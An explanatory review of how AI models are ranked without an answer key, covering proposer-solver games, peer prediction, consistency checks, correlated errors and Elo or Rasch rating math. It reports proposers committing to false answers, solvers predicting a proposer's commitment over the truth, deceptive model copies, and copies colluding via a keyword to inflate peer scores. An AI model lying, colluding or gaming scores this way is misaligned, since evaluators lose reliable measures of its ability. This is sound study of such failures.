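When two of five solvers know the answer, an honest proposer scores 0.24. A proposer with GPT-5.5's record would score 0.008 if its lies followed no pattern. This gap depends on solvers knowing who proposed each question, and in the main games they apparently didn't. Solvers then have to discount every question by the overall rate of 87%, which cuts the score from 0.24 to 0.13 for honest and dishonest proposers alike, with most of the loss falling on the honest ones.

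In a further set of games, models could reason until they were confident and could see who had written each question. A proposer named Erin had asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to the answer no. Qwen3.7-Max concluded that her commitments were unpredictable and reported a probability of 0.5, which guarantees a loss of 0.25. If a whole panel does this, Erin earns nothing, just as she would for a question about any other secret, and the solvers' reports no longer show whether they know that 2 + 2 equals 4.

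### Questions without a common answer

Some proposers' questions could split even an honest, perfectly calibrated panel. One question was whether the solver's own player name appeared on a list of five. Each solver had access to its assigned name, so it could answer correctly, but the correct answer differed between solvers. If two of the five solvers were on the list and all answered truthfully, the proposer would earn 0.96, the maximum. The argument about secrets does not apply here because the solvers have the private information, and it differs between them.

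But the proposer commits to a single answer, so solvers who truthfully give the other one lose heavily. After a series of such questions from Judy, GPT-5.5 observed that she seemed to commit to whatever was true of herself. Her name was missing from the current list, so it concluded that she had committed to "no", thereby treating a question about its own name as one about hers.

Another question asked whether exactly one of two statements was true: that 2 + 2 = 5, or that Erin had committed to 0 on this very question. The first statement is false, so the right answer depends on the second. If Erin committed to 0, the second statement is true and the right answer is 1. If she committed to 1, it is false and the right answer is 0. Her commitment is wrong either way. The rules allow such questions, and a solver can only guess which answer Erin committed to.

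Proposers also copied one another's questions from the public record of earlier rounds. arxiviq reports that duplicates in the question games rose from 3% of questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. Copying is a sensible strategy because a question that split one panel will probably split the next, but a copied question reveals little about its proposer's ability. The novelty filter that Gould and colleagues used in SKATE would not have prevented this, because it compared a proposer's new questions only with that proposer's earlier ones.

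### Predicting the proposer instead of the truth

All these cases follow from the decision to grade solvers against the commitment. A solver minimizes its loss by predicting what the proposer committed to, and knowing the truth helps only as far as the proposer is honest and competent. Kimi K2.7 acted on this when a proposer called Dave repeatedly asked whether the current year was 2025 and committed to yes, as he had done for 2026. Kimi believed that the commitment for 2026 was false, reasoned that Dave said yes to such questions regardless, and reported 1. It correctly predicted Dave's commitment even though it was wrong about the year, since the games took place in 2026.

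Solvers also lose points under this rule for knowing more than an honest proposer. In *MathDuels*, Kimi K2.5 counted 199 sets of numbers when there were only 98. If it had asked whether the count was odd and committed to yes, every solver that worked out the true count would have lost points. A solver far ahead of the field would constantly face this problem. To do well, it would have to work out what weaker models mistakenly believe, which it may be able to do. Its rating would then depend on that skill, and its discoveries would count for little on any question its proposers got wrong.

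Han and colleagues can reply that predicting other agents is a form of intelligence, and the leaders in their games also do better on other tests. But skill at predicting other agents is not the same as intelligence in general.

 

Reading opponents in poker also takes intelligence, but poker winnings are a poor guide to who is the better mathematician. Training a model on this reward would also train it to mislead.

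For programs, this is easy to fix by grading solvers against the program's true output. The researchers could have done so without running anything more, because the sandbox already ran every program twice to check that it gave the same result. Their summary describes only games graded against the commitment. SKATE grades by output, so a proposer there has nothing to lie about. With the same change, GPT-5.5's alternating commitments would not have affected anyone's score. Secrets would still earn nothing from a calibrated panel, because that result depends on the solvers' shared uncertainty and not on who supplies the answer.

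Plain questions are the reason to want a scheme without a judge, because they have no output to check. Showing solvers who wrote each question would reduce the reward for random lies, but it would not help when a proposer is sincerely wrong. If neither the proposer nor a judge can be trusted to give the right answer, the only other source is the solvers' own reports.

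## Scoring answers by agreement when nobody has the key

The simplest way to use those reports is a majority vote. The most common answer counts as correct, and a solver's score is the share of questions on which it gave that answer. The case for voting goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If all voters are right more often than not and err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

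Language models don't err independently. Kohli calculated that the panel of nine judges would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%, even with access to the correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure with 15 models. Their majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

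In a tournament, scoring solvers by how often they agree with the most popular answer can rank a worse solver above a better one. If the popular answer is right on 84% of the questions, a solver that is right on all of them scores 84%, while a solver that always gives the popular answer scores 100%.

Voting cannot find the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, put 330 mathematics questions to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise data understates how often all the models fail at once. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as an error shared by all the models.

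### Credit for predicting other answers

Peer prediction, a method devised for collecting honest feedback from people, replaces agreement with information. An answer earns credit for how much it improves the prediction of another solver's answer:

score = log₂ Pr(other's answer, given this answer) − log₂ Pr(other's answer).

Suppose two models check proofs, and each reports a flaw in 20% of them. Each model reports a flaw in 40% of the proofs the other flags and 15% of the proofs the other calls sound.

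| Model's report | Score if the other reports a flaw | Score if the other says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | log₂(0.40/0.20) = 1.00 | log₂(0.60/0.80) = −0.42 |
| Sound | log₂(0.15/0.20) = −0.42 | log₂(0.85/0.80) = 0.09 |

When one model finds a flaw in a proof, there is still a 60% chance that the other will call the proof sound. If the scheme rewarded all agreement equally, the first model would score better on average by hiding the flaw. Peer prediction gives much more credit for agreeing on a rare answer than on a common one, so the model's expected score is 0.4 × 1.00 − 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.15 for reporting the flaw and −0.11 for hiding it.

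Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, which means that no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. This requires the participants and whoever computes the scores to hold the same beliefs about how the answers relate, as Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) state in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. The condition matters most for an exceptional solver. If a model thinks its peer is likely to miss this sort of flaw, and puts the chance of a matching report at 15% instead of 40%, it expects to lose 0.20 by telling the truth and to gain 0.01 by lying. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium even when beliefs differ, as long as there are many participants and scorers whose beliefs all come from the same population.

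Other equilibria remain. If both models call every proof sound, their reports carry no information, and neither can raise its score by becoming honest alone. A scorer that kept using the table above would encourage such uninformative reports, because honest models score 0.04 per proof on average, while models that always answer "sound" score 0.09 and models that always report a flaw score 1. Qiu and colleagues deal with the problem by having another model supply the probabilities and, in theory, rewarding it for accurate ones. An answer that everyone always gives then scores zero, and no equilibrium scores higher than honesty.

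Some strategies score just as well as honest reporting, such as one in which every model swaps the words "flaw" and "sound". The theorem also assumes that the models have nothing to coordinate on except their honest opinions. Two models that reported a flaw whenever a proof had an even number of lines would predict each other's reports perfectly, and could score a full point per proof unless the scorer spotted the pattern.

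### Peer prediction with language models

In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a weak model estimates the probability of one participant's written answer, first without another participant's answer in its input and then with it. The second participant's score is the increase in the estimated probability. The experiments used 37,079 questions across 85 subjects and models ranging from 135 million to 405 billion parameters.

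The main test mixed honest participants with copies of the same model instructed to deceive. Models acting as ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the predictor. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor cannot work out the answer itself and so relies on the one it reads, which makes a misleading answer do more damage. Results for individual pairings were less regular. An honest Qwen2.5-3B outscored its deceptive copy on 80% of questions when the predictor had 360 million parameters, but an honest Qwen2.5-7B did so on only 44% when Qwen2.5-3B was the predictor.

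Catching deliberate lies is also easier than ranking honest models by ability. Larger Llama models tended to score higher, but average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge. On individual answers, scores from a 7-billion-parameter predictor correlated with correctness at −0.16, compared with 0.24 for scores from a judge of the same size. Without an answer key, a tournament organizer would have trouble telling whether higher scores meant greater accuracy.

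With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. The 360-million-parameter predictor was more resistant to deception, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a question that any chatbot can answer. They show a model, the critic, two responses and ask whether both come from the same source, such as the same article or scientific paper. Some pairs do and others are random mixtures. The score is

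(share of genuine pairs recognized) + (share of mixed pairs rejected) − 1.

A critic that recognizes 90% of the genuine pairs and rejects 80% of the mixed ones scores 0.7. This score is a lower estimate of the total variation distance between genuine and mixed pairs, which is the largest difference between any event's probability among genuine pairs and its probability among mixed ones. This distance is one measure of mutual information, or how much one response reveals about another. Shannon's measure, the usual one, has no upper limit, and in the worst case the number of samples needed to establish a value grows exponentially with that value. Total variation distance is at most 1 and is easier to estimate.

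The scoring method resists manipulation because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. A solver that only rewrites what it already knows cannot increase the information its response shares with anyone else's, so distorting or omitting facts cannot raise its score.

Robertson and Koyejo tested this on ten sets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions of each text, some faithful and others lazy or manipulative, and also served as the critic. The critic's score ranked a pair of faithful texts above a pair with one bad text 70% to 77% of the time for translations and summaries, but only 54% for peer reviews. When the researchers disguised summaries of Reddit posts by changing the case of letters or adding meaningless padding, the critic's score still ranked the pairs correctly 71% to 76% of the time. When they asked the same model which summary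 was better without showing it the source, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

The detailed scores are less reassuring. Human-written news summaries scored 0.64, and summaries that turned the news into a conspiracy theory scored 0.62. Real peer reviews scored 0.82, while deliberately lazy ones scored 0.89. GPT-4o-mini had written nearly all the texts in the comparison, so a human reviewer who noticed something different presumably shared less information with the other reviews. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the method measures information shared with peers, not correctness. They did not test a solver that fills its answers with details from the source just to increase the overlap.

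This gap would be even wider for the problems that models set one another, because two solutions to the same integral are easy to recognize as such even when both are wrong. A later framework, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), covers many scores of this type but protects against manipulation only approximately, limited by the error in estimating the information.

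### Letting the contestants grade each other

In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models grade one another's answers. Each model writes a question with a reference answer, the other seven respond, and every model grades all the responses except its own. The graders rank the responses in mathematics and give marks out of 100 in programming.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in mathematics and Qwen2.5-Max last. The mathematics ranking correlated at 0.71 to 0.74 with established tests, and the programming ranking at 0.81 and 0.93. Removing the reference answers from the graders' instructions left the rankings largely the same. The 1,960 grades in each subject came from only 40 questions, and the seven grades of each response are far from independent. The significance tests treat them as independent, so they make the differences between models look more certain than they are.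 Guo and colleagues also report a consistency of 70.7% for the top half of the table. If that means the average overlap between two lists of the top four, random lists would average 50%.

OpenAI's models gave an average of 79.9 to responses from their own family and 70.9 to responses from other families. For DeepSeek's two models, the gap was less than one point. OpenAI's larger gap may be due to favouritism, or OpenAI's responses may have been better. Comparing the marks other developers' models gave the same responses would help show which.

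Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, give more weight to the better graders without knowing in advance which they are. They designed the method for traits such as kindness, on which reasonable judges disagree. Each model compares pairs of responses by others, and from its choices a formula works out its trust in each model. A model's score is then the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the models that trust it:

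score of j = Σ (score of i × i's trust in j).

Each score depends on the others, but repeating the calculation leads to one stable set of scores. Search engines have used the same idea to rank web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages.

To check the method against known answers, Chang and colleagues used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Fifteen models answered the questions and chose between one another's answers without seeing the key. The resulting ranking differed from the true one on only 12 of the 105 pairs of models, and agreement this close would almost never happen by chance.

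But 11 of those 12 errors were among the best nine models, and among the best five the method misordered 5 of the 10 pairs, no better than chance. Grok 3 Mini, the true leader, came third, and Kimi K2 dropped from third to eighth. The weighting could do little to help, because the most trusted model's votes counted only 1.6 times as much as the least trusted one's. The test shows that a group of models can tell strong members from weak ones without a key, but not that it can identify its best member, which is the harder and more useful task.

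### Catching a system in a contradiction

When a single system contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if nobody knows the truth. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) developed this idea for cases such as chess programs stronger than any person and forecasts of future events. The tester needs questions whose correct answers must be related in a way that people can verify. For instance, an event cannot be less likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029, so a forecaster that gives 40% for 2029 and 30% for 2030 has at least one of them wrong.

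Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, extend the check to two models. They ask each model separately about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must have made an error together. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of the 10, they also both accept the true claim, so the check proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other 4, they do not both accept the true claim, and the result looks the same as agreement on the truth.

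In tests of 15 open models, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the written verdicts, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It exposes fewer of these errors as systems become more coherent. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently would remove the contradictions but could leave the false beliefs in place. Although a contradiction is solid evidence against a system, finding none is only weak evidence of the system's ability.

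### Shared errors and the lone expert

The measured correlation between models' errors varies with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Figures for people, which come from other research, are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation between models is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors.

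Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Among Chen's 15 leading and cheaper models, the correlation was 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 across families on a mixture of easier tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly. Their formula explains why. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

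Pr(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term depends only on accuracy, and diversity does nothing to reduce it.

The same formula shows how a system far ahead of its peers would score. Suppose one model answers every yes-or-no question correctly and each of the others is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose also that half of the correct answers are yes, and that errors are equally common whether the correct answer is yes or no. The perfect model agrees with each ordinary model on 80% of questions. Two ordinary models are both wrong on a share 0.04 + 0.16ρ of the questions, so they agree with each other on a share 0.68 + 0.32ρ. The table gives the average peer-prediction scores when the answer to predict comes from an ordinary model.

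| Correlation between ordinary models' errors | How often two ordinary models agree | Ordinary model's score | Perfect model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.375 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.28 |

If errors are independent, peer prediction gives the perfect model nearly three times the reward of the others. Once the correlation between errors passes 0.375, the perfect model gets the lowest reward. Kohli's figure of 0.39 and Chen's of 0.38 and 0.46 are just above that. The comparison is rough, because most of those questions had more than two options, so two wrong models could disagree, and because the break-even point changes with the error rate. Still, it suggests that the errors of current models are already correlated at close to the level where peer scoring penalizes a solver for being the only one to get the answer right.

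Copies of a model make this worse because they share nearly all their errors, yet each counts as another peer. They can also cooperate on purpose. Chang and colleagues told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to include the word "plebeian" in their responses and to prefer any response containing it. The copies' scores climbed rapidly as their number rose from one to five, although they did not always follow the instruction. An organizer could admit only one model per developer, but that would not rule out every connection between models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated link.

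Re-weighting the answers cannot fully solve the problem, because the only model that is right can produce the same pattern of agreement as the only model that is wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires something besides the answers, such as a program that checks the result or an argument that weaker models can follow. EigenBench leaves some room for such arguments, since its judges read the responses and might recognize a good one they could not have written. In the GPQA test, though, the judges saw only which options the models had chosen.

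## Turning outcomes into ratings

However a tournament decides which answers are right, it produces a table of successes and failures. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls this table a *response matrix*, with a row for each system and a column for each task. To rank the systems, a computer finds the ratings that would make the recorded results most probable, a method statisticians call maximum-likelihood fitting.

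### Three solvers and four problems

In this small table, 1 marks a success and 0 a failure.

| Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the best fit of the Rasch model, every solver's expected number of successes equals the number it achieved, and the same holds for every problem. If A has ability a and the problems have difficulties d₁ to d₄, then

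σ(a − d₁) + σ(a − d₂) + σ(a − d₃) + σ(a − d₄) = 3.

There are seven equations like this, one for each of the three solvers and four problems. Solving them gives ratings of 1.29 logits for A, 0 for B and −1.29 for C. Problems 1 and 2 have difficulty −0.87, and problems 3 and 4 have difficulty 0.87.

| Solver | Chance on problems 1 and 2 | Chance on problems 3 and 4 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
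| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 3 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 2 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |

Only the totals affect the result. B solved problem 4, which the strongest solver failed to solve, but gets no extra credit for it. Problems 3 and 4 have the same difficulty because each had one successful solver.

Adding 10 to all seven numbers leaves every difference, and so every predicted chance, unchanged. The data therefore don't determine where zero is, and we have to fix it by giving one participant, the *anchor*, a rating in advance. A logit is 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points, so anchoring B at 1500 gives A 1724 and C 1276.

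Four problems are far too few to trust those numbers. Even if we knew the difficulties exactly, the 224-point gap between A and B would have a standard error of about 286 points. Fitting abilities and difficulties together also stretches the scale when there are few solvers, since each new problem adds another unknown. With 18 solvers per problem, as in *MathDuels*, the stretch should be only about 6%. We can avoid estimating the difficulties by considering only which solvers succeeded on each problem, given how many did. This puts A only 0.83 logits above B.

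Now suppose all three solvers also solve a fifth problem. The easier we assume the problem to be, the more probable that result becomes, so the fit pushes its difficulty towards minus infinity. Each solver's chance of success on it then approaches 1, and the estimates of their abilities don't change. The difficulty of a problem that nobody solves goes to plus infinity, as does the ability of a solver who never fails.

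*Regularisation* keeps such numbers finite by penalizing extreme values. Xu and colleagues subtract λd² from the quantity they maximize for every problem of difficulty d. If the abilities in the example stay fixed, the fifth problem ends up at −4.05 when λ is 0.01 and at −2.15 when λ is 0.1, a difference of 330 Elo points. The choice of λ has little effect on solvers' ratings but affects proposers' ratings considerably, because *MathDuels* rates proposers by averaging the difficulties of their problems. Every solver solved the same 39% of the pool, and the penalty largely determines the difficulty of those problems.

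### What each kind of rating assumes

*The Token Games* rates models by the results of whole duels. Henniger and Poesia fit the Elo formula to all the results at once, a method known as the Bradley–Terry model. Since a draw counts as half a win for each side, a model that wins one duel out of six and draws the other five gets the same 58-point lead as one that wins three, loses two and draws one. A win by one point counts as much as a win by ten.

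Rating whole duels also makes the size of a rating gap depend on the length of the duel. Suppose model A scores in 20% of rounds, model B scores in 10%, and neither scores in the rest. Over 14 rounds, A leads by roughly 190 Elo points. Over 56 rounds, the same two models are about 415 points apart, because chance has less effect on the result of a longer duel. The 300-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in *The Token Games* is therefore not comparable with a 300-point gap in a tournament that rates single problems.

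A duel rating also combines how well a model sets puzzles with how well it solves them. GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting ranked fifth of 18 at solving valid puzzles but fourteenth in the ratings, because two thirds of the puzzles it set failed.

The model that Marro and colleagues use keeps the roles apart:

Pr(solver succeeds) = σ(solver strength − proposer strength − question residual).

The residual is how much harder a question is than its proposer's questions usually are. The model is called *bipartite* because it links two groups, solvers and proposers, even though the same systems belong to both. The data also can't fully separate a proposer's strength from its questions' residuals, because raising the strength by 1 and lowering all those residuals by 1 leaves every prediction the same. Marro and colleagues resolve this by assuming in advance that strengths and residuals follow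 bell curves centred on zero. They estimate the standard deviation of solver strengths at 4.5 logits and of proposer strengths at 5.8, and fix that of the residuals at 1. The fit therefore tends to attribute a question's difficulty to its proposer's strength when the proposer's other questions are hard too, and it moves the estimated difficulty of a weak proposer's only hard question towards that proposer's usual level.

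SKATE uses TrueSkill, which describes each model's skill with a bell curve instead of a single number. The middle of the curve is the rating and its width is the uncertainty. A surprising result moves the middle a long way, and the curve narrows as results accumulate. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) places TrueSkill in the same family as Bradley–Terry. The stated uncertainty is right only if the results are independent, which is doubtful in SKATE. When six models answer one question, their six answers produce 15 pairwise results. If the system treats these as 15 separate games, the curves will narrow too fast.

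SepaRank adds up standardized scores and doesn't model which solvers should succeed on which problems, so its unit depends on the spread of scores among the participating models. If three solvers have average losses of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, the best is 2.4 standard deviations ahead of the worst. If a fourth solver joins with a loss of 0.40, that gap falls to 0.33 standard deviations. The final score averages a solving part and a proposing part, so one very weak solver can reverse the order of two stronger models by shrinking their differences in solving but not in proposing.

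### The MathDuels leaderboard

Xu and colleagues anchor their scale by setting Grok 4.1 Fast's solving rating at 1500. A model's combined rating is the plain average of its solving and proposing ratings. These are seven of the 19 entrants, with the reasoning setting in brackets.

| Model | Solving | Proposing | Combined | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 | 1856–2000 | 1–2 |
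| GPT-5.4 (high) | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 | 1798–1975 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 | 1675–1807 | 2–6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 2043 | 1307 | 1675 | 1622–1740 | 3–8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (high) | 1922 | 1218 | 1570 | 1516–1628 | 4–12 |
| Grok 4.20 (high) | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 | 1443–1534 | 7–14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low) | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 | 1178–1303 | 16–19 |

GPT-5.4's solving rating is 221 points higher than GPT-5.2's. This is a difference of 1.27 logits, which multiplies the odds of success by about 3.6. GPT-5.4 should solve a problem 28% of the time if GPT-5.2 solves it 10% of the time, 78% if GPT-5.2 solves it half the time, and 97% if GPT-5.2 solves it 90% of the time.

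The order at the top depends on how much each role counts. GPT-5.4 is 54 points ahead at solving and Gemini 3.1 Pro is 151 points ahead at proposing. If solving has weight w, GPT-5.4 comes first when

54w > 151(1 − w),

that is, when w is above about 74%. Nothing in the results can say whether 50% or 80% is the right weight, since that depends on what the rating is for. Equal weights don't give the roles equal influence either. Solving ratings have a standard deviation of about 240 points across the 19 entrants, compared with about 160 for proposing, so solving does more to determine the order.

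Proposing arguably deserves less weight in a combined rating. Marro and colleagues warn against treating proposer strength as a capability that holds outside their protocol, because prompts and other set-up details affect how hard a model's questions are. They consider solver strength much easier to interpret. In *MathDuels*, Gemini 3 Flash at its low setting is the worst solver by 236 points but the eighth-best proposer, while Grok 4.20 is seventh at solving and last at proposing. A buyer who wants mathematics problems solved should probably use the solving rating, not the combined one.

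Xu and colleagues also limit the credit a proposer gets for a hard problem that it answered incorrectly. Such a problem counts towards the proposer's rating at its own difficulty or at the average difficulty of the problems the proposer answered correctly, whichever is lower. With an average of 1300, a problem rated 1800 would count as 1300, and one rated 1100 would still count as 1100. Without this cap, a model could raise its rating by writing problems too hard for itself and leaving the verifier to find the answers. The cap doesn't affect solvers, who get full credit for solving the problem.

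This safeguard is mild, however. A hard problem with a correct answer raises the proposer's average, one with a wrong answer barely changes it, and one that the verifier excludes is not counted. A model can therefore propose problems at the edge of its ability with little risk to its average.

### How wide the intervals are

The intervals in the table come from a *bootstrap*. Xu and colleagues drew 30 problems at random from each proposer's 30, allowing repeats, refitted the ratings, and did this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the ratings depend on which problems the models happened to write. The possible ranks are deliberately pessimistic, because they come from comparing the bottom of one model's interval with the top of every other's. On average, a model's possible ranks cover about five of the 19 places. The top two models and the bottom four are fairly clearly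 separated from the rest, but GPT-5.4 mini could be anywhere from fourth to twelfth.

These intervals leave out errors that a new draw of problems wouldn't reveal. If the verifier consistently misjudges some kind of problem, every resample contains the same mistake.

In *The Token Games*, GPT-5.4's rating of 1746 has an interval from 1628 to 1959. Claude Haiku 4.5 has no interval because its rating is fixed as the anchor, so any uncertainty about Haiku goes into the other models' intervals. For comparing two models' ranks, it is better to check directly how often they change places. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 took first and second place, in that order, in 97% of the bootstrap samples, but the same three models filled the top three places in only 61%. Henniger and Poesia also treated their three repetitions as separate tournaments, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.95.

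### The order of the matches

After each game, chess federations update only the two players' ratings instead of refitting the whole history. Each rating changes by K × (result − expected result), where K is a chosen constant. Suppose two players start at 1400 with K = 32, and each wins one game. The winner of the first game goes up to 1416 and the loser drops to 1384. The lower-rated player then wins the second game, which moves more points than the first, so that player finishes about 3 points ahead even though each has won once.

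That is reasonable for people, whose recent games are better evidence of their present strength, but a fixed AI model doesn't improve during a tournament. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two models and shuffled the same results into different orders. When one model won 60% of the matches, the ratings were stable. When it won 51%, the two ratings kept crossing, and only averaging over at least 100 orders stabilized them.

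Averaging ratings over different orders doesn't remove the influence of K. In one simulation, model A had a 51% chance of beating B, and B had a 75% chance of beating a third model. Averaged over 100 orders, B's rating was 20 points above A's with K = 1, but 7 points below it with K = 16.

Fitting the ratings to all the results at once solves the problem, because the fit depends on a sum over the results, which is the same in any order. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chess rule is a crude version of this fit that takes one step towards the best ratings after each match and seldom settles on them. If one rating is held fixed and there is enough data, the full fit has at most one solution. *MathDuels*, *The Token Games* and Critique-Resilient Benchmarking all use the full fit.

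### Cycles and the choice of opponents

A full fit still assumes that one number per model is enough. Suppose A beats B in 80% of duels, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. This could happen if each model's favourite kind of puzzle is one that the next model is weak at. If all pairs play equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the three models the same rating and so predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing, when the actual rate is 80% for one model and 20% for the other.

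An uneven schedule turns the cycle into a ranking. If A and B play 30 duels while the other two pairs play 10 each, A is rated about 62 points above C, even though C beats A four times out of five. A complete round robin, in which every pair plays equally often, avoids this unless someone enters a copy of B. A then has two opponents it usually beats, C has two it usually loses to, and A finishes about 106 points above C. A developer could exploit this by entering several versions of a model that loses to its flagship but beats the flagship's main rival.

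Every entrant in *MathDuels* also adds 30 problems to the pool. Five of the 19 entrants are OpenAI models, so together they wrote 150 of the 570 problems. These five differ enough that none is a true copy of another. Still, if one company's models tended to write problems in the same branch of mathematics, that branch would count for more in every entrant's solving rating.

Even without a cycle, the ranking of two systems can depend on which others take part. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which five voters rank three systems. Two rank them A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, but A beats B by five to zero. A therefore has seven wins in total and C has six, so Elo puts A first. Without B, Elo would put C first.

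Their alternative is to choose the ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise votes, which puts C first. This isn't obviously better, because A's perfect record against B ought to count if B is typical of what a model will face. The example shows that either A or C can defensibly be ranked as stronger, depending on the choice of opponents.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) describes two groups of users who rate six models, *a* to *f*. In the first group, 60% of users prefer the models in alphabetical order and 40% prefer the reverse. In the second, opinions are mixed, but every user's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. In both groups, 60% of users prefer the earlier letter in every pairwise comparison, so Bradley–Terry gives both the same ranking. The top three are a good shortlist for the second group because they include every user's favourite, but they are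 the three models that 40% of the first group like least. The same can happen when models are compared on different kinds of problem instead of by different users. A model that is best at 40% of mathematics and worst at the rest may finish last, and its rating alone won't show what it is good at.

### Comparing ratings across years

Two tournaments with no participants or problems in common can't be compared at all, because each has its own arbitrary zero.

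To compare ratings from two tournaments, we need something that appears in both without changing. This can be an old model that plays again with the same weights, prompts, tools and reasoning budget. If it was rated 1500 in the first tournament and 1350 in the second, we add 150 to every rating in the second. One shared model isn't enough to check the result, because its rating may have moved by luck. With several, we can see whether they all shift by the same amount. If strong models shift more than weak ones, the size of a rating point has changed as well as the zero, as would happen if the duels were longer in the second tournament.

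Shared problems can do the same job, but a problem that has been public for a year may be in the training data of newer models. Truong and Koyejo describe how LiveCodeBench, a programming test, has grown from 713 problems to 1,055. Older models attempted only the earlier problems, so the table of results for 72 models is 88.8% full. The models with missing results are mostly the weaker ones, so the gaps aren't random. Raw success rates would therefore reflect both a model's ability and the difficulty of the problems it received. A Rasch fit can correct for that if the overlap is large enough and the old problems haven't leaked into training data.

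Linking a new entrant to all the existing ones costs money. A twentieth entrant in *MathDuels* would have to attempt 570 existing problems, and the 19 others would have to attempt its 30, for a total of 1,140 new attempts. A nineteenth entrant in *The Token Games* would need 108 duels on the present schedule, which would cost about $280 at the average price per duel. Henniger and Poesia expect to run only some of the pairings in future.

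Old models also stop being useful as anchors once new systems beat them every time, because the results no longer show how much stronger the new systems are. The two then have to be compared through models of intermediate strength, and each step adds its own error. If every yearly link has an independent standard error of 30 points, the comparison across nine years has a standard error of 90 points.

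Even when ratings are perfectly linked, how much more a system can do after a given gain depends on the task. If the Rasch model holds, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten on every problem. A success rate of 1% rises to 9%, 50% rises to 91%, and 99% rises to 99.9%. Someone who asks single questions will barely notice the last of these changes, but for someone who needs 100 such steps in a row, with no chance to repair a mistake, it raises the success rate from 37% to about 90%.

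## What the ratings have been shown to measure

A tournament can rank models consistently and still measure something other than general capability. The usual check is to compare its ranking with the rankings from tests written by people.

### Agreement with other tests

Ratings from three of the schemes correlate well with scores on existing tests. Henniger and Poesia report rank correlations for *The Token Games* that range from 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam to 0.84 with ARC-AGI-2. For SepaRank, Han and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 with an average of ordinary benchmarks. A version of SepaRank in which the models could reason reached 0.95 with the benchmarks' common factor, the counterpart of Spearman's *g*. Marro and colleagues report correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 between their solver ratings and scores on three mathematics competitions.

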